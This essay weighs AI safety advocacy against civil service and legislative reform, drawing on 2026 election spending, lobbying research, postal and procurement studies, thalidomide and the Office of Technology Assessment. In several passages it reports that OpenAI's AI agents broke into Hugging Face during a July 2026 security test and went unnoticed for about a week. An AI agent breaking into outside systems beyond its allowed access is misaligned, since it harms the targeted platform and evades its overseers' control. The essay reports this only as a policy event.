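Gage also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its donations on elections, so adding the $40 million to the election totals would overstate what the safety side spent on candidates.

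The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. Sledge puts the two groups' combined spending at $21.3 million. Stan's figures total slightly more, with about $15 million spent for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

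Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the money had won Bores the seat, it would have bought only the difference between two candidates who both favoured regulation. Leicht also argues that a well-funded attempt to gain influence attracts opponents who can cancel it out for a fraction of the cost. Campaign staff reply that leaving Bores undefended would have given Leading the Future a reputation for ending careers. That could have frightened legislators in every state, but the effect can't be measured because it never happened.

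In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. It spent $4.8 million on the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, but the Democrat, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Most of Leading the Future's wins were in safe seats, and it finished with just over $20 million unspent. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two groups hostile to the industry targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

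These results are weak evidence of what the money did. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the eleven defeated targets were Republicans. Public First backed candidates of both parties, and its wins and losses largely followed party lines, as they would if its spending made little difference. One defeated target, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a Democrat, so the national swing does not explain his loss.

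Opinions differ on whether AI itself moved voters. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, in which fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important. The two results are compatible, since a voter may call AI a major factor when a pollster brings it up and still care more about prices or the president. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes part of the Democratic victory to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

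Voters opposed data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures, which is the clearest evidence of public feeling. But their opposition may come from worries about electricity bills, water or noise, and a legislator could respond by restricting construction without changing how models are tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, according to a letter that ten members of the House later sent to their leaders. The break-in was a focusing event, meaning one that draws sudden attention to a problem, and it happened when legislators already had a bill available.

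By mid-September the Republican senator Josh Hawley was leading an investigation. Members of both parties signed a letter urging House leaders to move quickly on AI legislation. According to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the signatories pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the House then left a day early for its recess until after the elections, because the Speaker had cancelled the last day of votes. President Trump had called fears about AI a hoax that Monday.

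Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the session after them too. The following month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee with most responsibility for AI, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". In July 2025 he had been looking for another way to override state AI laws. The break-in and the warnings that followed may have changed what he was willing to say in public, but Congress had passed no safety law by December.

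The dates help separate the effect of the break-in from that of advocacy. Independent audits and transparency rules were already in the June draft, so the break-in, which came later, cannot explain them. Legislators and the groups advising them had prepared these provisions, drawing partly on state laws. The urgency in September followed both the break-in and public warnings from researchers at AI companies. The change from overriding state laws to setting a floor for them came only after the Democrats had won both chambers, and safety groups, unions and the election result may all have contributed to it.

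The event and the earlier work of putting audits into a bill both contributed to this result, so the campaigners deserve only part of the credit. If a similar event doubled a ready bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20% (made-up figures) but did nothing for an unwritten bill, the work of preparing the bill would gain value from an event the campaigners did not control. Because that gain depends on such events, a single summer is poor evidence of a campaign's yearly return.

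### How often lobbying changes policy

AI advocacy has a short record, so evidence on lobbying in general is useful. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington around 2000, and found that policy did not change on about 60% of them. The resources of the competing sides explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. When policy did change, the change tended to be substantial.

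The remaining 40% is an upper limit on how often a given side succeeds, because some of the changes went against it. If, for illustration, half of them went the way a campaign wanted, its chance of success would be about 20%. By comparison, 2% of federal AI bills became law, but that rate includes many bills that nobody pushed hard. A campaign for a federal law on frontier AI is closer to the issues Baumgartner studied than to an average bill, so 20% is the more reasonable starting point, adjusted for current politics.

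The advantage of the status quo also explains some of the AI results. Campaigners did best when defending the status quo, in the fight over the moratorium, and have done worst when they needed Congress to act. General reformers face the same obstacle whenever they need legislation, such as a bill to change civil service hiring, so the base rate gives no reason to prefer general reform over AI-specific advocacy.

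The weak effect of money gives large donors reason for caution, but it applies mostly to issues that already have lobbyists on each side. Baumgartner's team found its issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, so it could not measure what happens when a neglected issue gets its first few advocates.

### The case for more advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that funders favored research too heavily over advocacy. He estimated that three people were researching US AI governance for every one advocating for it. He thought the main problem was that companies gain a great deal from releasing a model early and pay for only a small part of the damage if it proves dangerous. In his view, people already understand this problem well enough, and fixing it takes political effort more than further study.

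Green-Lowe answered three reasons for waiting. The first was that no AI policy is clearly beneficial. He replied that requiring a developer to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive. The other two were that advocates did not know how to win and had too few experienced political staff. He replied that more academic research would solve neither problem. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group and stood to gain if funders agreed with him, but readers can judge his argument without assuming he was impartial.

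Some readers doubted that advocates could outspend an industry about to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. They thought technical safety research was more promising, since companies would voluntarily adopt a cheap solution. Green-Lowe agreed that technical research was valuable but said he was comparing advocacy only with governance research. If he is right, a funder should move money from policy papers to lobbying, but his comparison doesn't show whether lobbying does more than general reform.

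Others feared that regulation would push investment abroad. Green-Lowe thought a large cut in the risk of catastrophe would justify some loss of American influence, and noted that companies already pay very high rents to stay near San Francisco. A critic replied that foreign competitors could gain ground even if no company moved.

The most practical disagreement was about party politics. One participant argued that advocates had turned fairly neutral Republicans against the cause solely by working through the Biden administration. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than that and could be overcome. But he agreed that relying on an executive order had been careless, because it needed no Republican support, and he advised campaigners to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The FRONTIER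 Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, met Green-Lowe's test. In the next Senate, a bill that only Democrats support would still fall short of 60 votes.

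## Judging civil service reform

Civil servants have to carry out the laws that campaigners win. For example, the reports that California's SB 53 requires from AI companies will lower catastrophic risk from AI only if somebody competent reads them, notices what is missing and tells a legislator or the public.

Able officials would also help write the rules, because they can tell a genuine industry objection from a convenient one. Without them, an agency is open to the undue influence that Vaintrob warned about. Engin, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that a regulator can require a system to be transparent without being able to judge whether it is.

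Skilled staff already on the payroll also save time in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government with its own investigators could have started examining the records as soon as it heard, while one that first had to hire a contractor might have taken months to begin.

All of this assumes that reformers know how to produce competent officials. Economists have mostly tested that assumption where they can measure the work, in post offices, customs houses, schools and purchasing departments.

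### Protecting officials from politics

Before 1883, American presidents and their parties gave federal jobs to supporters, who often lost them when the other party won. The Pendleton Act replaced this "spoils system" with competitive exams and protected the workers it covered from political dismissal. It first applied to about a tenth of federal employees, including those in 23 large post offices. In 1893 President Harrison extended it to 556 more post offices.

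Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this staged introduction to measure the reform's effects. They collected records of delivery errors in 2,319 cities and compared the change in each reformed city with the change over the same years in cities the reform had not reached. Clerks in a separate railway branch of the postal service had recorded the errors, so local post offices could not hide their own.

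Errors fell by 20% in the simplest comparison, and by about 15% once the researchers adjusted for post office size and other differences between cities. In the large cities with detailed accounts, each carrier handled 8–10% more mail and the cost per item fell by 10–12%. Reformed and unreformed cities had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same drop appeared in both waves of reform, ten years apart, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

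The post offices improved mainly because experienced people stayed. Aneja and Xu had expected the gains to come from exams bringing in better workers, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), but new hires resembled the old ones in literacy, age and other observable traits. Five years after the reform, about half the staff of an average reformed office were still patronage appointees. The gains were largest in election years, when unreformed offices lost many of their clerks.

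The same law did less for the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2022, *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices*) found that the law cut staff turnover by 25% and brought in more people with professional backgrounds, but did not raise revenue collected per dollar spent, even after 20 years. One reason may be that the Act exempted the lowest-paid jobs and the politically chosen heads of customs districts. The share of staff in those low-paid jobs nearly doubled after the reform.

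Aneja and Xu reply that the customs study covered only eleven districts, so its estimates are imprecise, and that their own result falls within that study's margin of error. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the customs result suggests that managers can get around a reform that covers only part of an organisation by hiring into the positions it doesn't cover. Moreira and Pérez also report that an independent agency rated only 42% of 71 civil service reforms funded by the World Bank as successful.

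More recent evidence on turnover comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide discretion over the staff of municipal schools. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because chance largely decides very close elections, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

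A year after the mayor's party changed, the share of headteachers replaced was 28 percentage points higher and the share of teachers replaced was 11 points higher. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a drop about a third the size of the gains from well-known successful measures such as smaller classes. Staffing and scores did not change at schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control, which rules out a local recession or crime wave as the cause. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos 2023) reproduced the main results. The disruption can begin before the new mayor arrives, since *Turnover* (Toral 2024) found that defeated incumbents also reshuffle staff before they leave office.

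These results support protecting ordinary officials from elections. They say much less about whether a government can make its officials more skilled.

### How much individual officials matter

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studies 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. It uses contract text to group identical goods, then follows procurement officers who worked for several organisations and organisations that used several officers. If a hospital pays less for the same item after changing officers, the new officer is probably the reason.

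The officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, each contributing roughly half of that. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. The study estimated the gain from improving weak buyers, but it did not evaluate a reform or show how to improve them.

The researchers think governments may find it easier to design policies to suit the officials they have. Russia gave domestic manufacturers an advantage in bidding by paying winners who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. The policy lowered prices by about 12% where the least effective quarter of officials ran it, but by only 0.7% where the most effective quarter did, and some of the most effective officials paid more. A rule that suits a weak agency can work badly in a strong one, so campaigners who draft an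 AI bill should ask who will enforce it. An agency with few specialists may do better with fixed reporting deadlines and outside audits than with a broad duty to judge whether a model is safe.

The postal result gives a rough idea of how much a successful reform might be worth. The earlier illustrative policy had a 0.3 chance of enactment, a 0.4 chance of good execution and a 20% effect on risk. If a reform removed 15–20% of the failures in execution, as the Pendleton Act did with postal errors, the chance of good execution would rise to about 0.5, and the expected reduction in risk would rise from 2.4% to about 3%. A campaign for the policy would have to raise the chance of enactment from 0.3 to 0.375 to achieve the same reduction.

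That calculation probably overstates the benefits of reform, because the quality of frontier AI testing is harder to measure than that of mail sorting or stationery buying. A postmaster can count misdirected letters and a finance ministry can compare prices, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a testing agency prevented. The agency could therefore do poor work for years before anyone noticed, and reformers would struggle to learn which of their changes had helped.

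Experience also goes out of date faster in AI. A clerk who knew the mail routes in 1885 still knew most of them in 1889, but someone who learned to test models in 2022 would have had to relearn much of the job by 2026. This makes keeping staff less valuable, so an AI agency would need constant training as well as secure jobs. The Post Office also paid enough to attract skilled workers, whereas AI companies can offer a good engineer several times a government salary.

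Postal customers also wanted the clerks to succeed, whereas AI developers may not want a regulator to find a fault, and they hold most of the information it would need. The evidence therefore applies best to the routine parts of AI regulation, such as logging incident reports, chasing late ones and keeping experienced staff through a change of government. A case from drug regulation is more informative about the harder work of judging a new technology against its maker's wishes.

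### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but let them go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. As a graduate student she had helped identify the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed about a hundred Americans in 1937 and prompted Congress to pass the 1938 law. During the Second World War she had studied how rabbits break down quinine and found that their embryos could not.

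Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought Merrell's evidence was poor. Many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than controlled studies. She told the company that its application was incomplete, and each time Merrell resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She asked Merrell about it, then asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy, which the company did not have. Merrell's representatives contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

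Late in 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for trials that needed no official approval.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and by June 1962 his colleagues had gutted his bill. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress passed a stronger version of the bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe, and to get patients' consent to trials. They also needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, where before they had only needed to wait for a deadline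 to pass. The agency put Kelsey in charge of a new branch that oversaw drug trials.

Competence mattered before and after the crisis. Kelsey's training explains why she asked about pregnancy, and her refusal to approve thalidomide gave Congress an example of a regulator preventing a disaster. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that FDA reviewers had begun in the 1950s to consider whether drugs worked, so the new law partly codified what they were already doing.

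But Kelsey could refuse thalidomide only because an earlier Congress had given the FDA that power. Britain had no such system when doctors there were prescribing the drug, so no British official had an application to reject. Luck played a part too. In 1960 the FDA approved another Merrell drug, MER/29, which the company withdrew two years later after it caused cataracts. Merrell had falsified data on MER/29, which made the reviewers' task harder, but the contrast suggests that having one excellent official did not make the whole agency excellent.

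For AI, Kelsey's case supports both civil service reform and advocacy. No US official can refuse a company permission to release a frontier model, so an official like Kelsey at an AI agency today could only warn people. If campaigners won officials that power, its value would depend on having someone like her in the job.

### Hiring, purchasing and procedure

Someone like Kelsey might not get through the application process today. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, describes a teenager who won a Pentagon hacking contest and then applied for a job there. Personnel staff who did not recognise the programming languages on his CV rated him unqualified. Agencies have often screened applicants by asking them to rate their own skills, which favours people who call themselves experts at everything.

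In *Recoding America* (2023), Pahlka argues that Congress and the White House keep adding requirements and seldom remove any, so officials spend their time proving that they followed procedure instead of checking whether a programme works. She and Andrew Greenway later published an agenda that calls for the power to hire the right people and remove the wrong ones, fewer procedures, better digital systems, and closer contact between those who write policies and those who run them. The agenda has more funding than it did a few years ago.

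Agencies must follow about 2,000 pages of purchasing rules, which favour contractors who specialise in following them. When an agency wants to buy an unusual service, such as an outside team to attack a model's safeguards, the most suitable firm may therefore never bid. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must also get White House clearance before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Clearance commonly takes six months or more. Without an exemption, an agency would need it to ask a dozen AI developers how they test for dangerous capabilities.

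Reformers in both parties have changed some of this. In December 2024 Congress passed the Chance to Compete Act, which tells agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-ratings. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the purchasing rules and set a target of filling posts in less than 80 days. Its hiring plan also included a question about how applicants would help advance the president's executive orders, although the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, later said that leaving it blank would not disqualify anyone. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal agencies want young talent. They need to rethink the pitch* that recruiting younger workers remains a bipartisan priority despite the administration's cuts.

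Most of these changes are to the rules, and there is still no good evidence that they have produced better officials. Reformers think the job has barely begun. Mullins (2026), in *How to Fix the Civil Service*, calls hiring an "arduous and ineffective nightmare" and describes OPM as an underfunded bottleneck. Schulman and Shriver (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 2*, want a comprehensive redesign.

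The agenda also has priorities other than AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Government Better* (2026), a set of ideas for politicians who won in November, focuses on their promises to voters, such as clearing backlogs and answering the phone faster. Such reforms might reach a benefits office long before they reach an AI regulator.

### Cuts and weaker job protection

The federal workforce shrank while reformers worked on hiring. According to OPM's *Workforce Changes*, the government had 258,108 fewer employees by September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, although some defence figures were incomplete. Nearly all of the loss came in the first year. Rowland (2026) cites a government watchdog's figure of almost 256,000 for 2025, or 11.3% of civilian staff, in *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*.

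Those figures are net of new hires. Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* count that about one in five workers has left since the start of President Trump's second term. The net loss understates the damage if new recruits know less than the people who left. Mullins reports that the Centers for Disease Control lost a quarter of its staff and the Securities and Exchange Commission a fifth.

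The federal government lost expertise faster than it lost staff. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, calculates that the total workforce shrank by 13% after the end of 2024, while the grades that contain most specialists shrank by 16%, and that the most experienced specialists left at the highest rate. More than 141,000 people took deferred resignation, an offer of several months' pay for agreeing to leave. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, describes an analysis of how many of them agencies had to replace. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left. That figure supports the programme as a way to save money, but it is more worrying than the number of replacements for anyone concerned about expertise.

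The administration has also weakened job protection. In February 2026 OPM issued a final rule creating a category of an estimated 50,000 policy-related posts whose holders would lose most of their rights to appeal dismissal. Separately, the administration has fired some protected employees on the theory that Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove them regardless of civil service laws.

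Courts have not settled that claim. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge, an unusual step because three judges normally decide (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October District Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration and said its argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

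There is a reasonable argument for giving presidents more control, since voters elect them to change policy and officials can obstruct it. Guo Xu, co-author of the postal study, told the American Economic Association that such discretion is a "double-edged sword", because politicians can use it for private gain. Akhtari and colleagues note that political appointment makes more sense for senior officials than for headteachers. Their findings and the postal results are therefore stronger evidence against dismissing ordinary staff than against the new policy category.

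For AI, however, some policy posts may need protection most. An official who delayed a powerful company's product, as Kelsey did, could easily fall into the new category. The company would then only need to persuade a political appointee to dismiss her.

The cuts strengthen the case for rebuilding. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI must include restoring the government's expertise, starting now. But the cuts also make federal reform a riskier investment, because a donor could pay for a better hiring process that the administration then chooses not to use. State governments, which already have frontier AI laws to enforce, may be better places for reform money until federal hiring recovers.

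### Signs that a reform is failing

The clearest warning sign is a change in rules without new hires to carry them out. By the autumn of 2026, federal departures had returned to about their normal rate and hiring had recovered to about three-quarters of normal. But *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that the government had hired one food inspector between January and August, compared with nearly 300 in a typical year. The veterans' department had hired six claims examiners instead of about 1,000. A law could likewise require an agency to test AI models while the agency lacked the staff to do it, so a funder should count the people in the specific posts that matter, not the government-wide total.

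The type of contract also matters. Of the 822 tax examiners the tax service hired, 821 were temporary or on fixed terms. The post offices improved by keeping experienced people, so a reform that fills an AI agency with short-term staff may produce quick results that fade when those staff leave. Fast recruitment can fail in the same way. Haddad reports that three in ten of the immigration enforcement agency's new officers have already left.

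Managers may also move work to jobs that the reform does not cover, as customs officials did after 1883. An AI agency could end up with a few well-tested specialists while political appointees or outside contractors make the decisions. Comparing who signs off on the agency's judgements before and after the reform would show whether this had happened.

OPM, which runs the reform, needs staff too, but it cut its workforce by a third and sought further reductions (Heckman 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*). A smaller office might manage with better software. Its size will not matter much if agencies start filling technical posts faster and keeping the people they hire, but if they do not, the cuts are a likely explanation.

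A reform is also in trouble if outsiders can no longer check it. In December 2026 OPM took two public workforce dashboards offline, calling this a precaution while it reviewed the data and their accessibility (Heckman (2026), *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*). The closure may be temporary, but Kettl and Haddad both depend on OPM's published figures. A funder who backs a civil service reform should therefore agree with the agency at the start that the agency will publish a short list of essential posts, how many are filled, and how long people stay in them. The funder should stop paying if the posts are still empty after two years.

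## Judging reforms of legislatures and elections

Legislators decide what powers and funding an AI agency gets and whether it keeps them. Reformers can try to improve these decisions by giving legislators more staff and expert advice, or by changing how politicians are elected. There is fair evidence that legislators without enough staff and advice rely on outsiders, but almost no evidence that a different voting system would make politicians more careful about disasters.

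### Who writes the bill

In many US states, lawmaking is a part-time job with little staff support. A legislator who wants a law on frontier AI needs a draft, research, expert witnesses and answers to objections. If an outside group supplies all of this for free, its bill becomes much easier to pass than anyone else's.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested whether short-handed legislators take up such offers. He studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators, most of them Republicans, together with companies to draft "model bills" that the legislators can introduce in their own states. Membership costs legislators $50 a year and companies between $7,000 and $25,000. In the early 1990s ALEC answered 100 to 200 research requests from legislators a month, often within hours. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin,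 recalled that he would take ideas home from its meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and claim them as his own.

A leaked ALEC document listed the 231 laws that states had based on its bills in 1995. Hertel-Fernandez compared it with a survey from the same year of how legislators spent their time. He adjusted for ideology, ties to business or unions, and the legislature's "professionalism", an index of salaries, session length and spending on staff and other resources. His model predicts 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and helping constituents, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. The median state enacted three.

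Resources mattered most where legislators already agreed with ALEC. For the most conservative state, the model predicts 11 more ALEC laws if the legislature is the least professional than if it is the most professional. For the most liberal state, the difference is three laws, which could be due to chance. A shortage of staff therefore seems to make legislators depend on groups they already like.

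This is a correlation across 49 states in a single year. Voters who prefer small government may choose both a part-time legislature and the kind of laws ALEC writes, and adjusting for ideology removes only part of that problem. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures, because a seat there is worth more, campaigns cost more, and donors matter more. Both claims could be right, since staff may weaken one kind of influence while expensive campaigns strengthen another. Legislators in California and New York, which have full-time legislatures, introduced 41 and 37 ALEC bills in 1995, but the two states were among those that enacted the fewest.

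The practice continued after 1995. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with the text of state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of them, or about 15%. Some legislators defended the practice to the Center for Public Integrity, saying that companies and interest groups have time to study a bill's effects and that writing one from scratch wastes effort. A few were not sure who had written the bills they sponsored.

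Legislators also copy other states' laws. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2018) followed 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014 and scored how closely each new law matched the wording of earlier ones. Less professional legislatures copied more, most likely because they lacked money for staff. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials, that a copied law is better than no law but achieves less than one that legislators have adapted to their own state.

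AI may be a partial exception. *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021), a later study of 18 policies, found that poorly resourced legislatures rework complex policies about as much as well-resourced ones do. Frontier AI laws are complex, so a poorly resourced legislature might put more work into one than into a simpler bill. Legislatures also copy for reasons other than a lack of staff. New York has one of the best-resourced legislatures in the country, but it borrowed California's text for the RAISE Act to get the governor's signature.

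Understaffed legislatures are both an opportunity and a danger for AI safety groups. A group with a sound model bill can offer it to dozens of states at little cost, but a company with a weak one can do the same and can afford more lobbyists. Funding model bills takes advantage of the staff shortage, and is quicker and much cheaper than campaigning for bigger legislative budgets to end it. The case for bigger budgets depends on the expectation that industry will usually win the contest to supply the draft, which ALEC's record makes plausible. No study has tested whether better-staffed legislatures write better laws on catastrophic risks.

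### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the late 1960s, members of Congress were voting on supersonic airliners and missile defences while relying largely on experts who worked for the president or for contractors. They created the OTA in 1972, and it opened in 1974. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties.

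A committee asked for a study, and the board decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then assembled an outside panel that included people from industry and their critics. The final report described what the technology could do and set out policy options without recommending one. OTA completed about 750 studies this way. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself.

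Some of the studies changed policy. In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to give lie-detector tests to many more officials, OTA reported that there was little scientific evidence for using the tests to screen employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them. Other reports had less effect. In a 1984 paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was so unlikely that policy should not be based on it. Congress kept funding the missile defence programme, but gave it less than President Reagan requested.

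OTA also studied catastrophic risks. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill between one and three million people, more than a one-megaton hydrogen bomb might. Such studies are the strongest argument for having an office like OTA, because they inform legislators about a danger before any disaster has happened.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. They reduced House committee staff by a third and proposed closing OTA. OTA's reports often took more than a year, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Critics said other bodies did similar work, and many Republicans had thought OTA leaned towards the Democrats since the missile defence studies. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, believed members could simply ask scientists themselves. Amo Houghton,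 a Republican on OTA's board, led an attempt to save it that passed the House, but the final budget closed the office in September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million for this, but the Senate did not agree. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had taken over part of OTA's work. It had produced occasional technology assessments since 2002, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has since grown to more than a hundred people.

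Nobody has measured whether Congress made worse decisions about technology after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, and doing so would be hard because there is no comparable Congress that kept such an office. OTA's history suggests that a small advisory body is cheap to run and easy to abolish. Its budget would be roughly $45 million in today's money, less than AI-focused super PACs spent on the 2026 elections. Congress's interest in OTA depended on which party was in charge, and few voters noticed when it closed.

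Speed would be a serious problem for a revived OTA. Its standard assessments took a year or two, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. The office would have to publish short, frequent assessments, which would leave less room for the wide consultation that made its reports credible to both parties.

### Who advises Congress on AI

In October 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin 2026) reported that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. In most offices, AI is one of several subjects a staffer covers. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the new Congress.

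Moran's record suggests that a determined member can do useful work without such help. At the end of June he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. Irwin describes Moran's bill as the only one that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. The bill had not become law, and more staff in Moran's own office could not have brought it to a vote.

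Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge in Congress and brief their committees' members. The majority party hires most of these staff. When the Democrats take over the House in January 2027, they will choose most of its few AI specialists, and some of the people who worked on the 2026 bills may leave. The studies of post offices and Brazilian schools found that services suffer when staff change with the party in power. Advising a committee is different work, and a new majority has good reason to want advisers it trusts, but the loss of experience is similar. A non-partisan body such as OTA or GAO avoids this loss.

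The main problem AI bills faced in 2026 was getting time on the House floor, which the leadership controls. More expertise would not have solved it, since committees had already approved dozens of bills. Reforms that make it easier to pass laws help whoever holds the majority. Senators could lower their 60-vote threshold by changing their own rules, for example, which would make it easier to pass a safety law but also a law that overrides the states.

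Extra staff would be most useful when members are writing or amending a bill. A well-staffed Congress could have produced its own version of LawAI's overnight analysis of the ban on state AI laws, perhaps before Senator Blackburn agreed to the deal. This is a reason to fund technical advice for legislators, including the fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices. It is a weaker reason to fund more congressional staff in general, since most of the new hires would work on other things.

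### Why politicians underinvest in prevention

Even a well-advised politician may see no advantage in preventing a disaster, because voters seldom notice one that did not happen. Frances Kelsey became famous only because thalidomide had harmed babies in other countries, so Americans could see what she had spared them.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They collected county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and training for firefighters. They then compared each county with itself over time, after removing national swings,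 to see whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there in the three years before the vote.

Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

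Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness spending. If voters were unsure which president deserved the credit, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. If they had short memories, spending in the final year should have counted for more than earlier spending, and it did not. They did not reward larger projects either, although those are easier to notice. The one clear pattern was that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for clearing a town's debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for things that people share, such as levees, which may be part of the reason voters do not reward it.

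Politicians seem to have responded. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief per person rose from $5 in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Counties that had given the president's party more support received more relief but not more preparedness spending.

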